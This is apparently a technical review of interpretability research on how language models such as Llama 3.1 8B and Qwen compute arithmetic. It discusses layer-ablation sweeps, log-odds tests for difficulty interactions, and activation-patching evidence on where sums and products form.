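The lead is the score of the first problem's answer minus the score of the second problem's answer. A recovery of 1 means the circuit does as well as the intact model, and 0 means it contributes nothing. Kisako and colleagues call this measure faithfulness and calculate it from token scores, not from the share of correct answers. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the task of naming a category, such as "flower" for roses, for which they used probabilities instead of scores.

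| Circuit taken from | Arithmetic | Subject-verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Spelling out an expression in words | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

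The arithmetic circuit does almost nothing for the three language tasks, but the language circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, or 38% to 48% of what arithmetic's own circuit recovers. The circuit for turning "2 × 12 + 3" into words, a task that requires no calculation, recovers 0.48. A large part of the arithmetic circuit may therefore serve to read the expression and pass on its parts.

Kisako and colleagues also chose, for each task, the smallest circuit with a recovery of at least 0.85. This reduced the transfer from the spelling task and made the division between arithmetic and language clearer. The arithmetic circuit does more than handle digits, since it worked nearly as well on problems written in words ("two times twelve plus three") as the circuit found for those problems, with a recovery of 0.53 against 0.57.

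This is good evidence that arithmetic and grammar use largely different connections, but two separate circuits can pass through the same layer, and removing that layer would damage both. Kisako and colleagues also tested which connections are sufficient for a task, whereas a sweep tests which layers are necessary. None of these studies shows a two-way dissociation between arithmetic and another ability at the level of whole layers.

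### Critical layers by model

The table leaves out layers 0 and 1 and Llama's layer 31, since removing any of these from Llama damages text of every kind.

| Model | Task | Most damaging removals | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | GSM8K and MATH500 | 23 | Accuracy falls by 60% to 80% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | GSM8K and MATH500 | 15 and 18 | Accuracy falls by 60% to 80% | Nepal and colleagues |
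| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 13, 15 and 18 | From 48% to 10% or 11% | *When Less is More* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare single-digit problems | Near the middle | Substantial drop from about 60% | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MathQA | None stands out | At most 6 to 8 points | Song and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | GSM8K | 11, 17 and 20, none clearly worst | From 37% to between 13% and 17% | *When Less is More* |
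| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | GSM8K | 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points at worst | Song and colleagues |

TheLAYERS most critical for arithmetic are late in some model families but not in others. They are late in Qwen 2.5 7B, at least on word problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, the critical layers (13, 15 and 18) are near the middle, and removing any single layer from 19 to 29 does little harm. Qwen3-8B has one critical layer near the start and two late ones, and no layer clearly stands out in Mistral. A sweep on products such as 47 × 86 could identify different layers in any of these models.

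## Testing whether harder problems depend on different layers

Most of these sweeps combine easy and hard problems in one score, so they can't show whether a model uses different layers for 47 × 86 than for 12 × 23. Harder products might depend on different layers, perhaps more or later ones. Alternatively, the model might use the same layers for every product but favor the right answer by a smaller margin on hard ones, so the same ablation causes more errors.

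Both hypotheses predict that removing a layer will lower accuracy more on harder problems, so a larger drop is not evidence for one over the other.

### Equal losses can look unequal

To separate the two, we need a scale on which the same damage looks the same at every starting accuracy. Log-odds come close to this. For an accuracy p:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 at 50% accuracy, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

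Suppose removing a layer costs 2 log-odds on easy and hard problems alike, which divides the odds by about 7.4.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 99% | 70% |
| Log-odds, intact | 4.60 | 0.85 |
| Log-odds, layer removed | 2.60 | −1.15 |
| Accuracy, layer removed | 93% | 24% |
| Drop in accuracy | 6 points | 46 points |

On a plot of accuracy, the layer would seem to gate only the hard problems, although the model depends on it equally for both.

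Equal drops in accuracy can also hide a difference between easy and hard problems. If ablating a layer lowers accuracy from 99% to 89% on easy problems and from 70% to 60% on hard ones, both drops are 10 points. But the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 2.5 on the easy problems and only 0.4 on the hard ones, so the layer matters much more for the easy problems.

### Testing for an interaction

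The proper test is for an interaction between layer and difficulty, meaning that the damage from removing a layer depends on the difficulty level. For each layer l, we calculate:

loss(l, level) = log-odds of the intact model − log-odds without layer l

interaction(l) = loss(l, hard) − loss(l, easy)

Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer removed | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Loss, easy | Loss, hard | Interaction |
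|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | | | |
| 10 | 77% | 36% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 42% | 11% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 24 | 88% | 25% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Removing layer 10 lowers the score on the hard problems by almost twice as many points as on the easy ones, but its interaction with difficulty is zero. By that measure, only layer 24 matters more for the hard problems than for the easy ones.

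The evidence that hard problems use different layers is an interaction that varies from layer to layer, so that the curve changes shape. A positive interaction at one layer isn't enough, because if the interaction were about 0.5 at every layer, hard problems would simply be more sensitive to any damage. That variation between layers should also be larger than the variation from the method. In a forum comment, Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, describes patching experiments on products such as 7 × 24 = 168, apparently in Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers). The patched-in answer took over in layers 22 to 24, depending on the operand, the digit and the patching scheme. A shift of one or two layers between difficulty levels would therefore be weak evidence.

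Even with log-odds, it is safer to compare levels on which the intact model is about equally accurate. Losses in log-odds show how the losses of lead compare only if the leads vary equally at both levels. If the leads vary twice as much among the hard problems, the same loss of lead changes the log-odds there by only about half as much.

Changing only the number of digits rarely gives suitable difficulty levels, because accuracy falls too quickly as the numbers get longer, as it did in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Varying the carries and zeros raises difficulty in smaller steps, and the templates that Balter and colleagues used are one way to vary the zeros. Answers should also have the same number of tokens at every level, since exact-match scoring penalises longer answers.

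A researcher can also pair each hard problem with an easy one on which the right token has the same lead in the intact model, then remove the layer and compare how much the lead shrinks on each problem. This works even when accuracy is near 100%. But the hard problems with large leads may be unusual ones with shortcuts.

The test also needs many problems. In the 99% and 70% example, with 1,000 problems per level, the 95% margin on the interaction would be about ±0.7 if we treat the four accuracies as independent. With 200 problems per level it would be about ±1.6, nearly as large as the loss. Most of this uncertainty comes from the easy level, where the intact model gets only about ten problems in 1,000 wrong. If it gets none wrong, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to both the right and wrong counts.

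### No sweep of graded multiplication found

A literature search found no study that removes single layers and tests the model on multi-digit multiplication of increasing difficulty, although one may exist. The closest experiments each lack some part of this design.

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and tested bare arithmetic, but only with single-digit answers and at one level of difficulty. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* did test multiplication, in a transformer trained on arithmetic, but removed attention heads instead of layers. One head was key to multiplying pairs of digits, and another to a different subtask. If layers in large models also specialize in subtasks, the layers a problem depends on could vary with the subtasks it relies on most.

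Nepal and colleagues came closest to comparing layer sweeps across levels of difficulty. They found the same critical layers at every level of MATH500, which favours the hypothesis that harder problems depend on the same layers but with less margin. However, their models wrote out their reasoning, so a harder problem might have needed more written steps rather than harder ones. When a model does longer multiplications without writing out steps, it has to do all the extra work within its layers.

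### Evidence that depth stays fixed

Csordás and colleagues make the main case against the idea that harder problems depend on later layers. They start from the expectation that later layers should matter more for problems with more stages, because a layer can use only the results of earlier layers.

To test this, they chose a position in the answer, skipped one layer at that position and all earlier ones, and measured how much the outputs of the later layers changed at the positions that followed. This gave each layer l an importance e(l), and they summarised the results as a depth score:

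depth score = sum of l × e(l) ÷ sum of e(l)

The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, with layers numbered here from 1 instead of 0. In a model with four layers, importances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give a depth score of 1.9, while importances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 give 3.1.

They calculated the score for the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for MQuAKE questions that chain different numbers of facts. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of facts. The score stayed flat as difficulty rose, both in Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and in the smaller Llama and Qwen 3 models they tested.

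A second experiment supported the same conclusion. It replaced the residual stream, at one token and one layer at a time, with an average that carried no information about the problem. This shows how deep into the network the model needs the information at that token. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) needed all the tokens until about the middle layers, and it didn't need the numbers for later steps any deeper than the others. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but the number again didn't depend on the step.

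The depth score measures a layer's effects on future tokens, so in multiplication it can miss a late layer that affects only the digit the model is currently writing. Suppose Qwen is about to write the first digit of 4042, and a late layer turns a near-tie between 3 and 4 into a clear preference for 4. Removing that layer could make the whole answer wrong. But the depth score compares two runs on the same text, so the wrong digit would never reach the later passes, and the layer could still get an importance near zero.

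The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B do matter for the current token, but the depth scores don't show whether their effect grows with difficulty. A similar score based on the log-odds losses from a layer sweep would include that effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared 12 models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag (picking a sensible ending for a passage), GSM8K, and AIME24 (problems from a difficult high-school maths contest). One of their measures is the layer at which the outputs, on average, stop partly cancelling the residual stream and start reinforcing it. They treat this as the point where the model finishes combining information and begins refining its prediction.

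| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 43 | 46 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is largely the same across tasks, but their figures show a small difference between language and maths. Seven of the 12 models had a greater depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and none had a smaller one. Difficulty is a poor explanation for this, and the kind of text probably matters more, because the pattern disappears between the two maths tasks. From GSM8K to AIME24, depth rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five.

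Hu and colleagues' other two measures use the logit lens to find the layer where the model's prediction starts to resemble its final one. Neither rises consistently with difficulty, and they acknowledge that both are somewhat unstable. In a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, one measure gives an effective depth of layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. A real change of a few layers would be hard to detect with a measure that varies this much.

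### Evidence that harder tasks use more depth

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a trained correction at each layer. For each final prediction, they recorded the earliest layer at which the predicted token ranked first.

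In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, words such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia recalled a three-token fact, later tokens emerged at earlier layers, with the first around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

Some of this reflects how common the words are. The early layers tend to predict very frequent tokens whatever the context, so "the" can appear early without any real computation. The result for facts may not carry over to products, because the main experiments include no arithmetic and the two tasks differ. After "New", the rest of "New York City" is easy to predict, but the first digit of a product reveals little about the middle ones.

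Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used a task whose difficulty they could control more precisely. The model reads a short story about a family and names the relationship between two people. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. This example takes two steps, and the stories in the paper took between two and ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one pass, as it does for a one-token product.

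They applied the logit lens to 100 stories at each length. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for the short stories.

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to find the layers at which information about one relationship moved to other tokens. They changed a word such as "brother" to "father", then restored the original internal values at one token and layer. In longer stories, information generally started to move between tokens in earlier layers. The model may therefore use more layers on harder problems by starting sooner instead of finishing later. If multiplication works the same way, we should look for new critical layers in the first half of the stack as well as the second.

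But the patching evidence is limited. Each setting had at most 30 stories, selected only for whether the change in wording altered the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a follow-up with more varied relationships, longer stories still had information leaving the changed word earlier, but it no longer reached the last token earlier.

### Skipping and repeating layers for each question

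Two studies approach the question by changing the order in which a model runs its layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, call such an order a program. A program might skip layer 8 and run layers 18 to 20 twice, without changing any weights. For each problem in DART-Math, a maths dataset with five difficulty levels, they searched for programs that produced the right answer.

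In three of their four models, harder questions increasingly required skipped or repeated layers. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-3B. At first sight, this suggests that hard problems need extra computation, but the starting accuracies also change. A question "requires" a different program only if the intact model gets it wrong, so the share of such questions rises when the intact model fails more often. We can calculate this share from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report:

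share = (accuracy with the best program − intact accuracy) ÷ accuracy with the best program

| Model and level | Intact accuracy | Accuracy with the best program | Share that needs a different program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, easiest | 42.3% | 92.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, middle | 19.5% | 68.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest | 8.6% | 44.2% | 81% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, easiest | 37.7% | 85.0% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, middle | 23.2% | 65.6% | 65% |
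| LLaMA-3.2-3B, hardest | 25.8% | 57.5% | 55% |

LLaMA's intact accuracy falls much less than Qwen's as difficulty rises, and its share is about the same at the easiest and hardest levels. Li and colleagues likewise attribute this exception to a mismatch between the dataset's difficulty levels and which problems are hard for LLaMA. Because the baselines aren't matched, the rise in the other models could as easily come from smaller leads as from a need for different layers. The search also tries many programs and checks them against the right answer, so some of its successes may be due to luck.

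*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on six models, with 2,000 questions at each level and three runs per search. Harder questions more often required repeating layers in five models and skipping layers in four. LLaMA-3.2-3B was again the exception, and on the paper's selection of questions it did better at the hardest level (24.4%) than at the easiest (18.8%).

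They also recorded which layers the shortest successful programs changed. In Qwen3-32B (64 layers), programs for easy questions mostly skipped layers at a few positions, while those for hard questions repeated layers throughout the stack. This is the most direct sign in either study that the relevant layers change with difficulty. But Qwen3-32B often failed to finish its answer within the 50-token limit. Westerhoff and colleagues found that one fixed program raised the model's accuracy at the second-hardest level from 16.6% to 33.5% by making it answer sooner, not by improving its reasoning. Some of the layer changes for hard questions may also have shortened the answer.

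Another of their experiments measured how fragile the successful programs were. They took programs that corrected a wrong answer with at least two changes to the layer order, then undid one change at a time. Undoing a change made the answer wrong again in 45% of cases in Qwen3-32B and 67% in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with the other models in between. Fragility depended on the model and hardly at all on difficulty, though Qwen3-32B's programs, and only those, became clearly more fragile at the hardest level.

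This result fits the smaller-lead hypothesis better than it might seem to. The experiment used only questions that the intact model got wrong, which partly matched the baselines. Among these questions, difficulty made little difference in five of the six models. Programs also corrected wrong answers that were close to the right one about 1.5 times as often as unrelated wrong answers. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most programs make a small adjustment to an answer the model had nearly reached. These findings don't replace a layer sweep, though, because undoing part of a program differs from removing a layer from the intact model.

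### Why the studies disagree

Differences in task, measure and training explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | What becomes harder | What it measures | Change with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | MATH level, number of linked facts | Effect of skipping a layer on later tokens | None found |
| Hu and colleagues | The task, from HellaSwag to AIME24 | Where the model seems to start refining its prediction | Little |
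| Gupta and colleagues | The kind of token and its position | When the final token becomes readable | Harder tokens appear later |
| Curth and colleagues | Number of family relationships | When the answer becomes readable, when information moves | More layers, mainly in larger models |
| Li and colleagues, Westerhoff and colleagues | DART-Math level | Whether a new layer order corrects the answer | More changes required in most models |

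Curth and colleagues argue that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect a change. This is plausible because most tokens in a written solution are ordinary words, even when the problem is hard. If five tokens in 100 used layers up to 25 and the rest used layers up to 15, the average would rise from 15 to only 15.5.

The averaging objection is weaker against Csordás and colleagues, who took the largest effect in each sequence so that rare uses of late layers would count. Their measure might still miss a change if even easy problems contain one token that depends heavily on late layers. The family stories avoid both problems because their answers are single tokens, so they are a better comparison for one-token products. But a chain of family relationships is quite different from a set of partial products, which the model could compute in parallel.

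An answer can become readable later on hard problems even if the same layers contribute equally to easy and hard ones. Suppose every layer from 15 onwards adds 1 to the right answer's lead. On an easy problem the lead starts at −2, so the right answer moves ahead after layer 17. On a hard one it starts at −6, so the right answer moves ahead only after layer 21. The logit lens would show a delay of four layers, although both problems used the same layers. The readability results from Gupta and colleagues and from Curth and colleagues therefore can't separate the two hypotheses. The patching results are better evidence, since a smaller lead doesn't obviously explain why information should move earlier.

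The clearest cases of models using more depth for harder problems come from specialised training. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on DeepMind Math, a set of generated maths problems. Some were standard transformers and others were MoEUTs, which reuse the same layer weights at different depths. All of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation, which contradicts the main finding on Llama and Qwen. The effect was stronger in the MoEUTs, especially when they weren't trained to predict the text of the question. However, Csordás and colleagues judged it by eye from only four examples.

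They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) on the arithmetic problems from DeepMind Math. An overall measure suggested that the model now used more depth, but in individual examples the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. The model still seemed to use the earlier numbers in parallel.

Curth and colleagues found a clearer change after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on their family stories. When they updated all the weights, the right answer emerged at a later layer for longer stories, and the models spread the computation over more layers. These models also lost their general language ability. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention steps, the models kept that ability, and the answer emerged at about the same layer for every story length. Patching still showed that these models used more layers to combine information in longer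 stories.

These results suggest that general language use limits how many layers a model can devote to one task. Early layers have to assemble tokens into words, and late ones prepare a prediction for any kind of text. A specialised model can use those layers for its task instead. Llama may also have changed less because its fine-tuning was weaker, with a learning rate a tenth of the one Curth and colleagues used. The models and tasks differed too, so we can't be sure.

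The best guess is that a general-purpose model multiplying without written steps relies on mostly the same critical layers as problems get harder, but the right answer's lead over other answers shrinks. Larger models might also use a few extra layers. This guess would be wrong if a sweep with matched baselines found large interactions between ablation and difficulty at some layers and none at others.

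## Telling where the product is computed from where it is merely needed

A model may need a layer for multiplication at every difficulty level even if that layer doesn't compute the product. The layer might instead move the operands to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, or turn an already computed product into a high score for the right token. A layer sweep can't distinguish these three roles, but activation patching can, because it tests what information the residual stream holds before and after the layer.

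### What patching should do for each role

Suppose a model is solving 7 × 24 = 168, and we copy in values at the equals sign from its run on 9 × 13 = 117. If we copy only the part of the stream that holds the first operand, and later layers use it, the model should answer 9 × 24 = 216. If we copy only the part that holds the product, it should answer 117. If later layers don't use what we copied, the answer stays 168.

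| Role of the layer | First operand copied before the layer | First operand copied after it | Product copied before the layer | Product copied after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the operands | 168 | 216 | 168 | 168 |
| Forms the product | 216 | 168 | 168 | 117 |
| Writes the answer | 168 | 168 | 117 | 117 |

Copying the operand stops working and copying the product starts working only at a layer that forms the product. This is idealised, because a model could bring in the operands over several layers or form different digits of the product at different layers.

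Copying the whole residual stream at the equals sign is easier, but it doesn't distinguish delivering the operands from computing the product. Once both operands of 9 × 13 have arrived there, a model given the copy will answer 117 whether or not the multiplication had already happened. The test can therefore locate only the layer by which the operands have arrived. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes a careful version for addition. At each layer, it overwrites either the last position or all the other positions with values from a second problem. It uses only pairs of problems that the intact model solves, and counts a success only if the model outputs exactly the second problem's sum. If copying the other positions stops working at some layer and copying the last position starts working, the operands have moved to the last position.

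### The early account: attention delivers, MLP steps compute

An early attempt to separate operands from results came from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and is now old. They asked it questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" and stored the output of every attention and MLP step. They then copied one output at a time into a run on a question with different operands, and measured:

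effect = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) ÷ P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) ÷ P\*(r′)]

Here r is the answer to the question the copied value came from, r′ is the answer to the question the model is solving, and P and P\* are probabilities before and after the copy. The measure is relative, so it can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, if P(r) rises from 0.1% to 1% and P(r′) falls from 90% to 80%, the effect is about 4.6, but the model still gives its original answer.

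At the last position, the attention steps of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP steps around layer 20 had large effects. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the attention steps carried the operands and the MLP steps produced the result. They tested this with pairs of questions that had different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A multiplication pair could be 7 × 24 and 8 × 21, which both equal 168. Copying a step's output from one question to the other should still disturb the model if the step carries operands, but should change little if it carries the result.

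The attention steps with the largest effects were the same in both tests. The share of the MLP steps' total effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from late MLP steps at the last position fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. In three other models, including LLaMA 7B, it fell from 33–44% to 5–8%. This is good evidence that the late MLP steps carry information about the result.

But a layer that only writes out an existing product would also pass this test, because its output depends on the result and not on how the model computed it. In another comparison, where GPT-J only had to find a number stated in the question, the late MLP steps accounted for 8.7% of the effect, so they do more than output numbers in general. They could still be writing out a result that earlier layers had computed, since a number retrieved from the text may reach the output by a different route.

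### Many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) clarified what the late MLP steps might be doing by examining their neurons, the individual units inside an MLP step. Most of its results are for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on problems with two operands and a one-token answer, across all four operations. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from a single position to the last one. From layer 16 onwards, a probe could read the answer at the last position. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) and replacing the others with averages was enough to keep the right answer's score high.

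Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the score of 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns raise it too, so no single neuron has to identify 158. In the same way, a rule for products between 160 and 175 and another for products ending in 8 would together single out 168. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and tested it by zeroing all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by 29% on average, from an initial 95%, and fell less on other problems.

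If Llama multiplies this way, the MLP steps of layers 16 to 31 compute the product together, and no single layer does it alone. Forming the product and writing it out would also overlap, because a neuron that raises the scores of all numbers from 160 to 175 does some of both. This would help explain why removing any one layer from 19 to 29 hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's score on word problems.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. This fits the idea that the model uses the same mechanism on harder problems, but the right answer ends up with a smaller lead.

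Findings about addition may not transfer to multiplication, because about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Llama also represents each number of up to three digits as a single token, which may lead it to learn rules about the number as a whole rather than its digits. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with one token per digit, such as Qwen, might work differently.

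### All for One: waiting, transferring, computing

Mamidanna and colleagues found out how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs. They developed their reduced model on A + B + C in three steps.

First, they withheld information about the other numbers from every token, extending the restriction by one layer at a time. Faithfulness collapsed when the restriction reached layer 15. Next, they stopped all tokens except the last from attending to other tokens from layer 15 onwards, apart from a marker at the start of the text. This did no harm. Finally, they reduced the layers in which the last token could attend to the others until only layers 15 and 16 were left, so it could not attend to them in layers 17 to 31.

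Waiting tokens still need to know that they are part of an arithmetic problem, and a token-conditioned average keeps that context. The other four replacements gave a faithfulness of zero:

- keeping each token's original embedding
- averaging over random tokens instead of arithmetic problems
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker
- running each token through the early layers by itself

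Mamidanna and colleagues think that the first two produced vectors unlike any the later layers normally receive, and that the last two left out the arithmetic context. The model therefore needs something the early layers do, even though they don't have to bring the operands together.

Delivering the operands takes only a few of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16. The reduced model still reached 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C after the 59 least important of these heads were removed. The logit lens showed the right answer among the top three tokens from about layer 24, in both the intact and the reduced model. Seven layers, 17 to 23, lie between the end of delivery and the point where the answer becomes readable, and the study doesn't locate the calculation within them.

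The same reduced design did less well on multiplication than on any other two-operand task:

| Problem | Faithfulness, Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

Since the intact Llama-3-8B solved 93.7% of the multiplications, the reduced version must have solved at least two-thirds of all the multiplications. So for most of these products, the operands don't have to interact before layer 15. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 37%.

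The failures may have several causes. Some products may require the operands to interact earlier, for instance if the model starts combining 7 and 24 at the position of the 24. The last token may also need more than two layers to collect information. Pythia and GPT-J needed transfer periods of seven and eight layers. Their reduced versions did better on multiplication (78.0% and 79.4%) than on addition (62.0% and 64.7%), although these older models may have solved mainly easy products.

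The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the loss on multiplication, which Mamidanna and colleagues tested only in symbols. On Llama-3-8B, faithfulness for A + B was 85.4% with symbols but 100% with "The sum of A and B is". A useful follow-up would be to repeat the experiment on products with a worded prompt, then shorten the waiting period and lengthen the transfer period separately to see which change recovers the failed problems.

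The products were also mostly small, since 56% of the 3,410 operand pairs within the study's limits include a one-digit number. A method that works for 7 × 24 could fail for 47 × 86.

On word problems and Python code, the reduced Llama-3-8B had a faithfulness of only 0.1% to 2.0%, even though the calculations were simple additions and subtractions. Interpreting "He gave Jane 7 cookies" as subtraction requires tokens to exchange information before layer 15. A layer can therefore be critical for word problems but unnecessary for the same calculation in symbols. That may be why removing any one of layers 2 to 18 hurt Llama's GSM8K score, and it is a reason not to assume those sweeps show where the model does arithmetic.

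### Where Llama forms a sum

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence about the gap between delivery and the readable answer in addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they studied Llama 3.1 8B on plain sums and on questions such as "What month is six months after August?". They used a training procedure to find a small part of the stream at the last position that holds one quantity, such as the starting month, then copied only that part from one problem to another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

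On the calendar and clock questions, copying an input in this way worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP step of layer 18. Just after that step, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Copying the answer worked 100% of the time after layer 18. This matches the middle row of the first table, where the layer uses up the inputs and produces the result.

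They then identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP step, that write to the part of the stream holding the sum. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the step reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum n and a cycle of length T, a group writes a direction with the angle:

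angle = 2π × n ÷ T

The group with a cycle of 10 gives the sums 12 and 22 the same angle, so it identifies only the last digit, while the group with a cycle of 20 gives them opposite angles. Together the groups pick out one number, as the hour and minute hands of a clock together give the time. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and when Feucht and colleagues zeroed only those two, the model shifted probability to neighbouring sums with the wrong parity. Such a specific error is much better evidence of what a component does than a general fall in accuracy.

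The model also uses this sum for other tasks. When the researchers copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. Copying in the other direction made the model output 14.

The evidence is less clear for plain addition, where copying an operand just before the MLP step worked only about 60% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suggest the operands are already more "fused" by that point, which would mean some of the combining happens earlier.

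These results may explain why layers 15 and 18 were both critical in Nepal and colleagues' sweeps of the same model. The number of months, days or hours to add reaches the last position at layer 15. The MLP step of layer 18, which accounted for most of that layer's effect in the sweeps, then computes the sum. Ablating either layer lowers accuracy by a similar amount, but the two seem to have different roles. It is unknown whether layer 18 also computes products. Many of the important neurons are specific to one operation, so layer 18 could compute sums while other layers compute products.

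### Patching products in Qwen

The most relevant evidence on multiplication itself is informal. It comes from Batson's forum comment on patching, apparently in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a large set of prompts such as "For example, 7x24=168", he recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each position from which the model predicts a digit. He then replaced the stream in one of three ways:

- Digit average: the mean stream over all problems with a chosen digit in a chosen place of the answer.
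- Answer average: the mean stream over all problems with exactly the chosen answer.
- Single swap: the stream from one problem with the chosen answer.

The probability of the patched-in answer was still very low at layer 20 but had reached its maximum under all three schemes by layer 24. The logit lens had barely begun to show the answer at layer 24.

The three schemes have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement useful. A single swap copies the operands along with any product, so by itself it can't show that the model has multiplied. An answer average, taken over problems with the same product, should blur the operands and keep the product. For 168, it can mix 7 × 24, 8 × 21, 12 × 14 and others, but the only pair of operands below 100 for 161 is 7 and 23, so that average still contains both.

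Averages can also fail when the information is present. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an example from a six-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The researchers tried to replace the carry into one column of the answer. When they took the new carry from a single problem whose column had nearly the same sum before the carry, the digit changed as predicted in 85% to 95% of cases. Using the average over all problems with that carry worked in only about 10% of cases, because the average also changed the column sum. A low success rate for Batson's averages at layer 20 would therefore be weak evidence that the product was missing.

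The single swap at layer 20, which replaced the last position's stream with one from another problem, did not change the answer. It should have if that position already had everything it needed, so later layers must still have been bringing in information from the original operands. By layer 24, this had mostly stopped. Qwen therefore seems to finish moving operand information to the last position much later than Llama, where the last token could collect all it needed in layers 15 and 16. The averages suggest that the product is also in place by layer 24.

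Layer 23, whose removal ruined Qwen 2.5 7B's maths, is in the middle of this transition. It could deliver operands, form the product or do both. The operands may still be arriving there, and Nepal and colleagues found that its attention and MLP steps both contributed to the damage. Batson's comment doesn't give the number of problems or any margins of error, so the result is best treated as a reason to run a full experiment on layers 20 to 24.

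### Why readable, used and computed are different findings

Patching changes the model's internal values, while probes and the logit lens only read them. A successful reading shows that an outside method can recover the information at a layer, but not that the model uses it or that the layer computed it. The model uses the information if changing it changes the answer in the matching way. A layer computes the information if it becomes usable only after that layer, because of what the layer added.

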